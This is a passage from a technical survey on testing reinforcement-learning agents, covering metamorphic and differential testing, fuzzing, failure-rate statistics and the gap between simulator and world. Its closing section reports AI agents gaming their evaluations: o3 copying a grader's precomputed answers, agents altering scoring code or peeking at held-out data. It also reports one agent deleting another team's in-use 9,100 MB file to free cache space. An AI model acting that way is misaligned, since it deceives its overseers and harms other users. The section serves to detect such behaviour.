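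The same argument works for the number of steps in a deterministic task, meaning one without chance. Let *C*<sup>π</sup> be the number of steps the policy needs and *C\** the smallest possible number. If the policy needs 14 steps from *s* and 17 from the easier start *t*, then

$$C^*(t)\le C^*(s)\le C^{\pi}(s)=14<17=C^{\pi}(t)$$

The first inequality holds because *t* is easier, and the second because no policy can beat the optimum. The policy therefore takes at least 3 more steps than optimal from *t*, although nobody knows the optimum for either start. The 14 steps from *s* might also be far too many, but this comparison can't show that.

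Eisenhut, Torralba and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing*, improved the method by calculating how much easier one start is than another. This lets a tester detect smaller faults, and even use a second start that may be slightly harder:

| What the tester knows about *t* | Most steps an optimal policy could need from *t* | Steps wasted if the policy needs 17 |
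| --- | --- | --- |
| at least 2 steps easier than *s* | 12 | at least 5 |
| no harder than *s* | 14 | at least 3 |
| at most 2 steps harder than *s* | 16 | at least 1 |

Eisenhut and colleagues derive these margins automatically from a formal description of a planning puzzle. Their method found bugs much faster than searching for better plans did, and combining the two approaches almost always worked best. Many simulators lack such a description, so a tester has to design the relation by hand.

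Testers can easily design a relation that isn't true. In the highway game that Eniser and colleagues wrote, the other cars never change lane or speed, so removing one can only help. In real traffic, removing a car might let a faster one move into the gap, so a worse result from the supposedly easier start wouldn't prove that the policy had made a suboptimal decision.

### Results from three games

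Eniser and colleagues tested trained agents in Highway, LunarLander and BipedalWalker, a game in which a two-legged robot crosses rough ground. They made situations easier by removing a car, lowering the lunar surface or smoothing the ground, and harder by doing the opposite. They made only one small change at a time, because a policy is unlikely to do worse in a situation that is much easier. For each state, they tried up to 500 harder versions and reported a bug if the policy failed less often from any of them than from the original state.

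Highway is small enough that exact answers can be computed. On average, the method identified 553 of the 589 bugs among the test states, or 94%. In LunarLander, at least half of the failures were unavoidable, so reporting every failure as a bug instead would have sent developers looking for faults that didn't exist.

Estimating failure rates takes many runs, so Eniser and colleagues also compared single runs with the same random seed. They call a failure a *seed-bug* if another policy would have succeeded under that seed. A good decision can also lead to a seed-bug. Suppose a car can pass an obstacle on the left with a 1% risk of collision, or on the right with a 5% risk. Passing on the left is better, but under some seeds the car would crash only on the left, and that crash would be a seed-bug. Such cases were rare in LunarLander, where 98% of the seed-bugs also counted as bugs when the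 researchers compared failure rates over 50 runs.

### Household robots

Metamorphic relations can also show when an agent completes its task inefficiently. In *Detecting Non-Optimal Decisions of Embodied Agents via Diversity-Guided Metamorphic Testing* (December 2025), Wu, Tang and colleagues tested four models that look for objects in simulated homes. One model took 367 steps to reach a toilet, but only 113 when given an intermediate goal to visit on the way. The second route also led to the toilet, so the first was at least 254 steps too long.

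They made four kinds of change, none of which should let an optimal agent finish sooner:

| Change | Tests in which the agent then needed fewer steps |
| --- | --- |
| Head for a different object for the first quarter of the run | 33.6% |
| Replace one action in the middle of the run | 20.3% |
| Narrow the camera's field of view | 36.9% |
| Change the materials or lighting in the home | 37.0% |

The overall average was 31.9%, compared with 27.3% for the best of six other methods. The models had learned by imitating shortest paths rather than by reinforcement learning, but the test uses only the lengths of the runs, so it would work the same way for either.

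These results are harder to interpret than the example with 14 and 17 steps, because the models have no map and must search for the object. Some of the shorter runs exposed a weakness. In one home, a model overlooked a bed in bright light and took 149 steps to reach it, but needed only 44 in dimmer light, where the bed stood out. In another home, however, the detour took the model through more of the home, so it had a better idea of where to go afterwards. That run proves that a shorter route existed, but the model could not have known about it at the start. A robot that sensibly searches the nearest room first will look inefficient whenever the object is in the last room it searches.

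### Finding a better policy

A tester can also keep the situation fixed and change the policy. *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (Tappler, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues, 2025) extracts simple rules from a trained policy. In Pac-Man, one rule is to go north if food lies to the north, a ghost is to the west and no wall blocks either direction. The method extends each rule to symmetrical situations and forces the policy to follow it there. If the reward rises, the policy had learned the rule for some directions but not others. The method found weaknesses in 11 environments.

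Sievers, Eisenhut and Hoffmann (2026), in *Policy Comparison Oracles for Action Policy Testing*, compare a policy with other versions from its own training. A version that is worse overall may still do better from a particular state. If it does, that proves the tested policy has a bug in that state. The tester can also switch between versions during a run to combine their strengths.

He and colleagues instead train a new agent, called a *challenger*, to compete with the agent under test. Their method, Delta, is a form of *differential testing*, in which a tester gives the same input to several programs that should do the same job and investigates any difference in the results.

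Training another agent in the usual way can take weeks for a large system, so Delta reuses the records of a safety test. For two hours, a search program varies the starting state to provoke failures while Delta records every state, action and reward. An *offline* learning algorithm then trains the challenger on these records without running the simulator again. In the last stage, both agents run from the same starts, and Delta reports an issue whenever

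$$R(\tau_{\text{challenger}})>R(\tau_{\text{agent}})+\delta$$

Here *R*(τ) is the total reward of a trajectory, and δ is a minimum margin that the tester can set. He et al. set δ to 0 in all their experiments.

The challenger can beat the agent it learned from by combining the good parts of different runs. Suppose the agent reaches a junction in 5 steps in one run and then needs 20 more to reach the goal. In another run it takes 15 steps to reach almost the same place, but only 6 from there. A challenger that combines the better halves needs about 11 steps. The two states can't be identical, because a deterministic agent would have continued the same way from both, so the challenger has to generalise what worked in one state to a similar one.

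He and colleagues tested Delta on five standard control tasks. They compared three offline algorithms, and BCQ, which keeps the challenger's actions close to those in the records, found the most issues:

| Task | Agent's average return | BCQ challenger's average return | Issues | Regions of starting states with an issue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CartPole | 495.7 | 496.0 | 106 | 81 |
| MountainCar | −129.8 | −128.2 | 3,752 | 58 |
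| Acrobot | −81.3 | −84.2 | 5,450 | 467 |
| Hopper | 3,162 | 3,204 | 1,739 | 1,649 |
| Walker2D | 3,926 | 4,004 | 1,543 | 1,508 |

The average is 2,518 issues per task. The last column shows how many cells contain at least one issue when the possible starts are divided into a grid. MountainCar's 3,752 issues came from 58 cells. When He and colleagues grouped the agent's runs by similarity, they found three or four patterns of behaviour. There can therefore be far more issues than separate faults.

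Delta found 50.2% more issues than the best of three safety-testing methods, averaged over the five tasks. All the methods used the same challenger, so the gain comes only from Delta's better choice of starts. It favours starts that are unlike earlier ones, starts where the two agents behave differently, or starts where the challenger wins by a lot. Without the preference for large wins, it found 59% fewer issues in Acrobot.

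### What a win or a loss proves

In a deterministic task, if the challenger earns a higher return than the agent from the same starting state even once, that proves the agent is suboptimal. The difference in return is a lower bound on the agent's regret from that state. This holds even if the challenger does worse from every other starting state.

He and colleagues also argue that a challenger that fails to beat the agent confirms that the agent is near-optimal. This doesn't follow. If the agent scores 80, the challenger scores 78 and the optimum is 100, Delta reports nothing even though the agent's regret is 20.

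The challenger is also likely to share the agent's blind spots, because it learns from the agent's own runs. If a car always follows trucks, its runs contain no overtaking, so a challenger that stays close to the recorded actions would follow trucks too. Both cars would get the same return, and Delta would miss the agent's regret however many starts it tried. When discussing the limits of their experiments, He and colleagues more accurately call their counts a lower bound on the agent's issues.

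The results also show that the number of issues found depends heavily on the challenger. On Walker2D, BCQ challengers found 1,543 issues in an agent, while challengers trained with another algorithm, CQL, found 779 in the same agent, even though their average return of 3,997 was almost as high as the BCQ challengers'. A tester who used only CQL would have found about half as many issues and rated the agent more highly.

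A tester could learn more from a challenger's loss by first checking which weaknesses the method can detect. As in mutation testing, they could deliberately weaken the agent, for example by cutting its training short, and see whether a challenger trained on the weakened agent's records beats it. If challengers beat most of the weakened agents, a challenger's loss to the original agent is some evidence in the original's favour, though it is little evidence about other kinds of weakness.

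### Lucky wins

If chance affects the outcome, a worse policy can get a higher return in a single run. Overtaking is optimal if it succeeds 99% of the time, but a car that always follows gets a higher return in the 1% of runs where the overtaking car crashes. A tester who ran each car once from each of 10,000 starting states would report about 100 issues in an optimal policy.

He and colleagues address this by running both agents five times from each start and reporting an issue only if the challenger's returns are significantly higher at the 5% level. On a version of Hopper with random gusts of wind, this produced 88 issues. But a 5% threshold allows as many as 50 false alarms for every 1,000 starts on which the agents are equally good, so the number of real issues among the 88 depends on how many starts the search tried. The tester can check which issues are real by rerunning the reported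 starts with new seeds.

Metamorphic tests have the same problem. Eniser and colleagues estimate each failure rate from 50 runs and compare a state with up to 500 harder ones. Suppose the policy fails 10% of the time from every one of these states, and no policy could do better. Each harder state would still show fewer failures than the original state about 43% of the time by luck, so 500 comparisons would almost certainly produce a false alarm. Highway has exact answers that can expose such errors, but LunarLander doesn't. Eniser and colleagues leave a proper statistical treatment to future work.

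Some of the same researchers use a stricter rule in a later paper, *Using Action-Policy Testing in RL to Reduce the Number of Bugs* (Eniser, Lin and colleagues, 2025). They run the policy several times from each start, pair up the runs, and report a bug only if the easier start gives a lower return in every pair. With five pairs, two equally good starts would produce a false alarm about 3% of the time. They then used the reported states as extra starting points in training. This clearly reduced the number of bugs in two of six tasks, reduced it slightly in two, and had mixed results in the other two.

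### Trivial wins

With δ at 0, any improvement counts as an issue, however small. In Acrobot, the agent swings a two-part pendulum up to a target height and loses 1 point per step. The challenger needed about three more steps than the agent on average, yet Delta reported more issues in Acrobot than in any other task. Two agents of similar ability will each do better than the other from some starting states. Even a challenger trained only to copy the agent's actions produced 2,900 issues in Acrobot. Each issue proves that a better run exists, but the improvement may be a single step in an episode of about 80.

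Some of the issues did matter. When He and colleagues retrained each agent on the runs its challenger had won, the average return in Walker2D rose from 3,926 to 4,399. Failures from the known unsafe starts fell by 98%. A new two-hour search still found 105 failures, down from 252, so retesting only the old cases would have overstated the improvement.

A tester can filter out trivial wins by setting δ to the smallest loss that would matter to a user. Choosing δ is fairly easy when the reward counts steps, but harder in Hopper, where the reward combines speed, staying upright and a penalty for excessive force.

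### When the reward function is wrong

Comparisons based on return or cost all assume that the measure is right. With a discount factor of 0.95, looping forever in the corridor is optimal for the delivery robot, so no other policy can get a higher discounted return, and none of the robot's states counts as a bug by that measure.

Delta could even make a good robot worse. It compares total undiscounted reward, which is higher for looping than for delivering on any long run. If the robot delivered its parcels and the challenger had learned to loop, Delta would report the working robot as faulty. Retraining the robot on the challenger's winning runs would teach it to loop.

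He et al. suggest adding any missing concern to the reward function and rerunning the test. Steinmetz et al. let the tester use a different objective from the one used in training, which is simpler here. If the objective is to deliver the parcel wherever possible, every state from which the robot loops is a bug, because another policy would deliver the parcel from there. The tester can write this rule without knowing the best route or the right discount factor, but has to think of checking delivery.

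## Searching for failures and estimating how often they occur

A tester can easily recognise a crash, a fall or a missed goal without knowing the optimum or having a better policy to compare with. Finding the situations that lead to these failures is harder, because a well-trained agent may fail in only a few runs out of thousands, and each run takes time to simulate.

A test case consists of a starting state and the random choices of the run, as in *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning*. *Random testing* draws both at random and is the baseline for the other methods, which use information about where failures are likely, such as a low return.

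Searching for odd actions is a poor way to find failed runs, because most odd actions do no harm. In *MDPFuzz*, Pang, Yuan and Wang (2021) took a driving agent that had won part of a competition in the simulator CARLA and forced its steering fully left or right in randomly chosen frames. Each drive lasted ten seconds, or 100 frames. Forcing the steering in one frame caused no collisions in 1,000 drives, and forcing it in half the frames caused a collision in only 11.5% of drives.

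### Fuzzing the starting state

MDPFuzz applies fuzzing to starting states. It keeps a pool of starts and repeatedly picks one, preferring those where a small change has a large effect on the return. It alters that start slightly, for example by moving some cars, and runs the agent. If the agent crashes, MDPFuzz records the altered start. Otherwise it adds the altered start to the pool if the return was lower than before or the run was unlike earlier runs.

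To measure how unusual a run is, MDPFuzz fits one statistical model to single states and another to pairs of successive states. It then computes

$$d = p(s_0)\prod_t \frac{p(s_t,s_{t+1})}{p(s_t)}$$

Each fraction estimates how likely the second state is to follow the first. A low *d* marks a run that went through unfamiliar states.

Pang and colleagues fuzzed five systems for 12 hours each. Three of them had learned by reinforcement learning:

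| Task | How the system learned | Starts tried | Crashes found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Driving in CARLA | reinforcement learning | 3,477 | 162 |
| Driving in CARLA | imitation learning | 3,167 | 88 |
| Avoiding aircraft collisions | supervised learning | 161,543 | 136 |
| Three agents sharing a space | reinforcement learning | 531,200 | 81 |
| BipedalWalker | reinforcement learning | 6,602 | 124 |

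The MDPFuzz paper compared the tool with a version that lacked the measure of unusual runs, and that version found fewer crashes. The paper did not compare MDPFuzz with random testing. The only hint of how random testing would have performed is that two hours of random sampling before the first test produced a single crash. At that rate, 12 hours would have produced about six.

### The replication of MDPFuzz

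In *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, Mazouni and Gotlieb (2024) found serious bugs in the original MDPFuzz code. In the task with three agents, for example, the program stored each starting state in a form that changed during the run, so the pool filled up with final states. After they fixed the bugs, the simpler version found more crashes than full MDPFuzz in three of the four tasks they reran.

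They then rewrote both versions from scratch, added three tasks and gave each method 5,000 tests. Both fuzzers beat random testing in six of the seven tasks. The simpler fuzzer always found at least as many failures as full MDPFuzz, including 33% more in CARLA and 175% more in the aircraft task. In every task except CARLA, MDPFuzz spent more time measuring how unusual the runs were than running the agent. None of the 20 other settings they tried justified this extra work, so the measurement apparently doesn't help.

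The exception was Lunar Lander, where all three methods tied. With the terrain fixed, a start is just two numbers, the horizontal and vertical force on the spacecraft, so Mazouni and Gotlieb could run the agent from 4 million evenly spaced starts. It failed in about 0.5% of them. The failures were concentrated in certain regions, which should have favoured a guided search, and they regard the tie as a limitation of searching by small changes. Such a grid is impossible for most tasks. A start in CARLA has 406 numbers, so even two values for each would give 2⁴⁰⁶ combinations.

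### Genetic search over episodes

*A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2022) presents STARLA, a method that searches over whole episodes. STARLA starts with 1,500 ordinary episodes and creates new ones from them. It either joins the beginning of one episode to the end of another, at a point where each option has about the same value to the agent in one episode as in the other, or changes one state slightly and lets the agent continue from there.

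STARLA's search favors episodes with a low reward, episodes in which the agent's chosen action scored barely higher than the next best, and episodes that a separate model rates as likely to fail. That model learns from earlier episodes which groups of similar states tend to appear in failures.

In CartPole, a failure meant that the cart left its track. STARLA found 2,367 failures in a budget of 5,441 episodes, compared with 1,789 for random testing. In Mountain Car, where a failure meant going over the left-hand edge, it found 466 in 2,948 episodes, compared with 390. These gains of 32% and 19% shrink to 25% and 11% if the 1,500 initial episodes count towards the budget. The agents failed in 33% and 13% of random episodes, so a few dozen random runs would have found failures in either agent. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about finding rare failures.

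STARLA replays each joined episode at the end of the search to check it, because the agent never ran these episodes. If the agent chooses a different action from the recorded one, STARLA replaces the state the agent observes with the recorded state, and it discards the episode if the agent still chooses a different action. Zolfagharian and colleagues defend the replacement by noting that the two states are usually similar and that real sensors are imprecise. Even so, a failure that depends on such a replacement might never occur in an undisturbed run.

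### Predicting failures from training records

Training produces thousands of episodes, including many failures. *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models* (Biagiola and Tonella, 2023) presents Indago, a tool that uses these episodes to train a small neural network to predict from the starting conditions whether the agent will fail. Such a network is called a *surrogate model* because it replaces a slow simulation. Indago searches for conditions with a high predicted risk of failure, changing whichever condition affects the prediction most, and runs the agent only on the final candidates.

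They tested agents that park a car, make a simulated humanoid walk, and drive around a track. Each method proposed 100 starting conditions per task:

| Method | Failures in Parking | Failures in Humanoid | Failures in Driving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random testing | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Generate many at random, keep the riskiest | 13 | 1 | 5 |
| Improve one old failure step by step | 13 | 3 | 11 |
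| Genetic search from old failures | 27 | 4 | 42 |

This worked even though the predictions were often wrong. In Parking, only 24% of the failures that the network predicted were real, and it missed 83% of the real ones. But when random testing finds one failure in 100 tries, a predictor is a great help even if only a quarter of the failures it predicts are real.

The search that finds the most failures is not necessarily the most useful. Biagiola and Tonella grouped failures by how the agent behaved and measured how evenly they were spread over the groups, from 0% (all in one group) to 100% (spread equally). In Driving, the 42 failures from the genetic search scored 13%, while the 11 from the step-by-step search scored 87%, so most of the 42 were versions of the same failure. After further training, the agents succeeded in all the failed cases, which shows that the failures were avoidable.

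### Starting near danger

*Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* (Tappler, Cano and colleagues, 2022) finds dangerous starting points without using the agent. In the video game Super Mario Bros., a search program tries actions until Mario dies, backs up to a point where it has an untried action, and continues until it completes the level. The points it backs up to are close to danger, but Mario can still survive from them.

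The tester replays the program's actions up to one of these places and then hands control to the agent for 40 steps. One agent died in about 38% of these tests. Another, which could only run and jump to the right, died in 10%. Handing over slightly earlier or later revealed deaths at places where the first test had found none. The search took a few minutes on a laptop, whereas training took several days on a cluster, and testers can reuse its results for any agent that plays the same level.

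Tappler and colleagues did not compare the method with random testing, so its advantage is unknown. The 38% also isn't the agent's failure rate in ordinary play, because the agent might never reach those positions by itself.

### Old failures and new policies

A tester who has collected 100 failures will naturally want to rerun them on the next version of the agent. The result can be misleading, because retraining changes which situations cause trouble. *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* measured this in four simplified Atari games, counting a failure if the game ended within ten steps. The researchers used MDPFuzz to collect failures of one policy and then ran the same cases on 20 other strong policies:

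| Game | How often the other policies failed |
| --- | --- |
| Asterix | 42% |
| Breakout | 24% |
| Seaquest | 50% |
| Space Invaders | 88% |

In Breakout, a new policy would pass about 76 of every 100 cases that the old policy failed, even if it were no better overall. The comparison favors the new policy because the tester chose cases that the old one failed. If the tester had instead chosen cases that the new policy failed, the old one would probably have looked better. The high figure for Space Invaders may partly reflect positions that no policy could survive, since the researchers could confirm only 38% of those cases as survivable.

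Failures found in one version of a system are even less informative about a later version trained on them. Pang and colleagues retrained the aircraft system on its crashes and ran a new 12-hour search, which found 29 crashes, down from 139 before retraining.

Replaying the situations in which an agent failed during training sometimes reveals failures in the finished agent. When Biagiola and Tonella did this with the Parking agent, it failed 31 times, more than with any of their searches. But with agents trained on easier versions of the three tasks, replaying produced only one or two failures per task, while a guided search found 3, 12 and 10.

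Test cases can stay useful for longer if they are chosen using several policies. The reusable suites were built by running each candidate on 15 policies and keeping those that many policies failed and at least one passed. This raised the failure rates of other policies by roughly 5 to 17 percentage points. Such a suite can reveal common weaknesses early in development, but finding a weakness peculiar to the new policy still requires a new search.

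### Different searches find different failures

*Gimitest*, an open-source tool, makes it easier to try several testing methods on the same agent. Most reinforcement learning environments have a "reset" function that starts an episode and a "step" function that carries out an action. Gimitest lets the tester add code before and after each function, for example to set the starting state or log what the agent does. It can't yet run tests in parallel, and its developers haven't studied it with separate simulators such as CARLA.

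They used it to compare three searches on a Lunar Lander agent. Random testing showed that the agent was especially unsafe when the initial force pushed it down and to the right. A genetic search and a fuzzer instead found tight clusters of failures. The agent also used its left engine more in the guided tests and its main engine more in the random ones. All three searches tested the same policy, so a tester who used only one would have seen different weaknesses depending on which they chose.

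### How many clean runs are enough

Developers also need to know how often the agent fails in ordinary use. A tester can estimate this by sampling starting conditions and random choices with the probabilities they would have in use, then calculating the share of runs that fail. Mazouni and colleagues describe a formal version of this approach, *statistical model checking*, which estimates the probability of a failure from simulated runs and gives the likely error in that estimate.

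If no run fails, the rate could still be above zero. With a failure rate *p*, the chance of *n* independent runs without a failure is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this chance to 5% gives

$$n=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}\approx\frac{3}{p}$$

because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p* when *p* is small. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3/*n*. If the true rate were higher than this, a clean result would have had less than a 5% chance.

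| Runs without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
| --- | --- |
| 100 | 3 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

Tappler and colleagues use the same formula to decide how many times their search must repeat an action for all its possible outcomes to appear. For an outcome with a probability of 10%, 22 repetitions give 90% confidence that it will appear at least once.

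Running 300,000 drives would take 43 days at the pace of the first CARLA test, which ran about 3,500 drives in 12 hours. Even if none of them ended in a crash, the test could not rule out a rate of one crash per 100,000 drives. Each drive lasts only ten seconds, so that rate means a crash about every 278 hours of driving, which is far too often for a real car.

A single failure raises the upper bound to about 4.7/*n*, so the tester would need about 474,000 runs to support the same claim. If the developers retrain the agent to correct the failure, the tester has to start counting again from zero, because the earlier runs tested a different policy. The runs must also be independent. Repeating a test case with the same start and random choices adds no information, and 300,000 runs from only 100 starts reveal little about other starts.

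### Correcting for a guided search

A tester can't simply treat the share of failures in a guided search as the agent's failure rate. In Driving, the same agent failed in 42 of 100 cases from the genetic search and in 1 of 100 random cases. The first figure mainly reflects how well the search avoided cases the agent could handle. For the same reason, a tester can't apply the 3/*n* rule to a guided search that finds no failures.

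*Importance sampling* makes it possible to test dangerous situations more often and still estimate the ordinary failure rate. The tester gives each run a weight, equal to its probability in ordinary use divided by its probability in the test. If *p*(*x*) and *q*(*x*) are these two probabilities, and *f*(*x*) is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the estimated rate is

$$\hat p=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,f(x_i)$$

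Suppose the road is icy on one real drive in 1,000, and a tester simulates 1,000 drives, half of them on ice:

| Road | Share of real drives | Share of test drives | Weight | Crashes in 500 drives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Icy | 0.1% | 50% | 0.002 | 20 |
| Not icy | 99.9% | 50% | 1.998 | 0 |

The raw crash rate is 2%, or 20 crashes in 1,000 drives. Weighting each crash by 0.002 gives a total of 0.04, and dividing by 1,000 drives gives a rate of 4 in 100,000, so the raw rate was 500 times too high. Ordinary random testing would have included about one icy drive in 1,000 and would probably have found no crashes.

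This estimate is less certain than it looks. One crash on a road without ice would have added 1.998 to the weighted total and raised the estimate to about 204 in 100,000, and 500 drives without ice are too few to rule out such crashes. Importance sampling reduces the number of tests needed to measure a known danger, but not the number needed to show that supposedly safe situations are safe. The estimate also depends on how common ice is, and would triple if three drives in 1,000 were icy instead of one.

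The tester also needs to know the probability of each test case under the search, and every possible failure must have some chance of appearing. The tester rarely knows these probabilities for fuzzers and genetic searches, because the chance of trying a particular start depends on everything the search has tried before. In practice, the tester can first use a guided search to find where failures cluster, then design a new random test that visits those regions more often, with known probabilities, and estimate the failure rate only from the new runs.

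### The gap between the simulator and the world

These calculations give the failure rate in the simulator. Suppose the simulator has no ice, and the car completes 300,000 drives without a crash. The upper bound on its crash rate is 1 in 100,000, but with the numbers above the real car would crash at least 4 times in 100,000 drives. Ten times as many crash-free simulated drives would lower the bound to 1 in a million without making the real car any safer.

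Some of these gaps are deliberate. Pang and colleagues set up CARLA so that the other vehicles never cause a crash, which makes every crash the agent's fault. This is sensible for finding faults, but real drivers make mistakes, and the agent's response to those mistakes affects how often it crashes. The 0.5% failure rate in Lunar Lander similarly applies to one fixed terrain, with every initial force in the range equally likely.

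To carry a simulated rate over to the world, a tester would have to know how often the agent fails in reality where the simulator predicts success. If this happens in a share δ of real runs, then

$$p_{\text{real}}\le p_{\text{simulated}}+\delta$$

By the same 3/*n* rule, a tester needs about 300,000 real runs without such a case to show that δ is below 1 in 100,000. With that many real runs, the tester could have measured the real failure rate directly.

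Simulators are still hard to avoid. Zolfagharian and colleagues point out that recordings of real systems seldom include unsafe states, because collecting them would be dangerous. They suggest starting the search with simulated episodes and then running the new, riskier episodes on real hardware. A small number of physical tests can't establish a low failure rate, but they can reveal errors in the simulator for the tester to correct. For example, the real car might stop safely in a case where the simulated car crashed, or the other way round.

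The tester can also check parts of the simulator separately, for example by comparing simulated and measured braking distances on wet and dry roads. Where a value remains uncertain, such as the grip of worn tyres, the tester can repeat the simulations over its plausible range and see how much the failure rate changes. Varying values this way covers only the properties that somebody thought to include in the simulator.

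## Looking for behaviour no test was written for

An agent can score well, pass every check and still do the wrong thing. Suppose a tester runs two delivery robots in the corridor for up to 100 steps, one that delivers and one that loops for the bonus:

| Recorded quantity | Delivering robot | Looping robot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total reward | 11 | 50 |
| Collisions | 0 | 0 |
| Moves | 3 | 100 |
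| Visits to the pad | 1 | 50 |
| Parcels delivered | 1 | 0 |

A test that requires at least 10 points and no collisions passes both robots, because it doesn't count parcels.

A pass-or-fail test applies a fixed rule to certain features of a trajectory, so two trajectories with the same features get the same verdict, whatever else happened in them. Repeating the test doesn't reveal those other differences, because it checks the same features every time. To find behaviour that the author of the test didn't think of, a tester has to look at runs that passed.

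### Searching for varied behaviour

*Quality-diversity* search looks for runs that differ from one another. The tester chooses a few numbers that describe how the agent behaved, called *behaviour descriptors*, and divides their ranges into a grid. The MAP-Elites algorithm picks a stored starting condition, changes it slightly, runs the agent and finds the run's cell in the grid. If the cell is empty, it stores the run. Otherwise, it keeps whichever of the two runs has the higher quality score. The finished map holds one example of each kind of behaviour found.

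Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024), in *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning*, adapted this to testing policies. They defined quality as a low total reward, so each cell keeps the agent's worst run of that kind. They also tried Novelty Search, which ignores reward and looks only for new behaviour. Each method had 5,000 tests per task:

| Task | MAP-Elites | Novelty Search | MDPFuzz |
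| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lunar Lander | up to 206% more failures than random testing | up to 152% more | about the same |
| Bipedal Walker | 30% more | 56% more | 17% more |
| Taxi, a grid game | up to 12% more | 23% fewer | 27% fewer |

Finding more failures didn't always mean finding more kinds of failure. In Lunar Lander, MAP-Elites filled 189% more cells with failures than random testing did, but there was no significant difference in either of the other tasks. Even the Lunar Lander result depends on the descriptors, which were the spacecraft's position and vertical speed when it first touched the ground. But the final states of the failed runs were up to 30% closer together than under random testing. Mazouni and colleagues suggest that the spacecraft came down in many different places and then hit the same edge of the landscape.

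The choice of descriptors also affects how many failures a search finds. In Bipedal Walker, Novelty Search found 90% more failures than random testing when it used one pair of descriptors and about 20% fewer when it used another.

These experiments still used a pass-or-fail rule, such as "the spacecraft crashed", to decide which runs were failures. To find other problems, a person has to look through the passing runs on the map, and a grid of 50 by 50 cells can hold 2,500 of them. If the descriptors for the delivery robot are pad visits and final distance from the goal, every run ends up in the same corner of the map, wherever the robot starts. This is because, with a discount factor of 0.95, looping earns more discounted reward than delivering, even from the cell next to the goal. A tester would notice that corner immediately, but if the descriptors were speed and battery temperature, the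 loop would look like ordinary driving.

A tester who suspects reward hacking should probably reverse the definition of quality and keep the highest-scoring run in each cell. The search needs no more runs than the other methods, but someone has to design the descriptors.

### Recording what the reward omits

It usually takes little effort to log quantities that the reward function leaves out, such as energy used, distance travelled or damage done. The looping robot makes 100 moves where a delivery takes three. A count of 100 alone might only mean a slow delivery, so the tester needs to compare it with a baseline, such as the count for a simple hand-written controller.

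Software agents are easier to monitor than robots because a computer can record every file they touch. Atinafu and Cohen (2026) did this in Reward-Hacking Agents, a benchmark where an agent carries out machine learning tasks and receives a single score. Each episode starts in a fresh workspace that logs which files the agent opens and changes. A tester can use the log to catch an agent that altered the scoring code or looked at the held-out data while training its model.

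A log doesn't show which changes matter. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes a test in which an agent had to free up space in a shared cache. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using. Free space, the obvious measure of success, went up. A list of deleted files would include this one, but a tester who didn't know about the other team would have no reason to object. Logs also omit effects that nobody records or that the simulator doesn't model, such as scratches on the corridor wall.

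### A second measure kept out of training

The tester can also track a separate measure of success, as developers can with a more trusted verifier when training a language model. For the delivery robot, this could be the number of deliveries, which would fall to zero when the robot learned to loop.

The second measure has to stay out of training, because an agent rewarded for it can learn to exploit its flaws too. Developers can also optimise for it by accident. If they train 20 versions and keep the one with the most deliveries, they are optimising for the delivery counter, although far more weakly than training would. The version they keep may be one that drops parcels just past the sensor, where they count as deliveries.

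For programming tasks, the second measure is often a set of hidden unit tests. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared hidden tests with two other ways of detecting cheating: a language model that judges the solution and a check for edits to the test files. It hides a random 30% of each problem's test cases, up to ten, without telling the agent. An agent that writes the visible answers into its program should fail the hidden cases. The paper found that the model judge was highly effective in unambiguous cases and that the hidden tests improved detection only slightly. An honest program with a bug can also fail a hidden test, so failure doesn't prove cheating.

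Hidden tests also can't detect when an agent reaches a right answer in the wrong way. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) describes a run in which OpenAI's o3 had to extract certain identifiers from a 50 MB log. Doing this honestly takes roughly eight commands. The model instead found the grader's file of precomputed answers and copied them in two commands. The answer was correct and passed the hidden check, but the record of opened files revealed the shortcut.

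### Reading trajectories

Anyone who reads a single run of the looping robot will see the problem, because it happens in every run. For rarer behaviour that occurs in 1% of runs, the 3/*n* rule means a tester has to read about 300 randomly chosen runs to have a 95% chance of coming across it. Reading 50 gives a chance of only about 40%, and in either case the tester still has to recognise the behaviour when it appears.

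Reading the highest-scoring runs first is a good way to find reward hacking. The designer expects a delivery to earn 11, so a score of 50 needs an explanation. Sorting by score doesn't work when a verifier gives every accepted answer the same score. The tester can then pick out runs that succeeded suspiciously quickly, as o3 did with its two commands, or that solved a task reviewers thought almost impossible. Neither approach is likely to find harmful side effects that earn no reward, so some random runs are worth reading too.

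Reading episodes can also show that the environment is at fault. Auriel W, who has worked on reinforcement learning for Google's Gemini models, gives the example of a simulated sales system that returns outdated records (*How to Stop Shipping Low-Quality RL Environments (with Examples)*). The agent acts sensibly on what it sees, is penalised and learns to avoid the correct procedure. Someone who looked only at the reward would think the agent was weak. Her rule of thumb is that if more than 5% of episodes fail because of the environment, developers should repair it before blaming the model.

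Reading runs takes a lot of time, so developers increasingly ask language models to do it. Meta's HackBench measures how well they do (杨, 2026, *Meta AI 推出 HackBench 基准*). It contains 169 runs by AI research agents. The median run is over a million characters long, and the runs average 264 commands, of which typically only one is a cheat. The models had to identify the exact commands that were cheats. Claude Opus 5 did best, with an F1 score of 64.88 out of 100, which combines the share of flagged commands that were cheats with the share of cheats that the model flagged. All but one of the other models scored below 53. Deciding whether a run contains any cheating may be easier than finding the exact command. In 128 of the runs, the researchers had inserted the cheating themselves.

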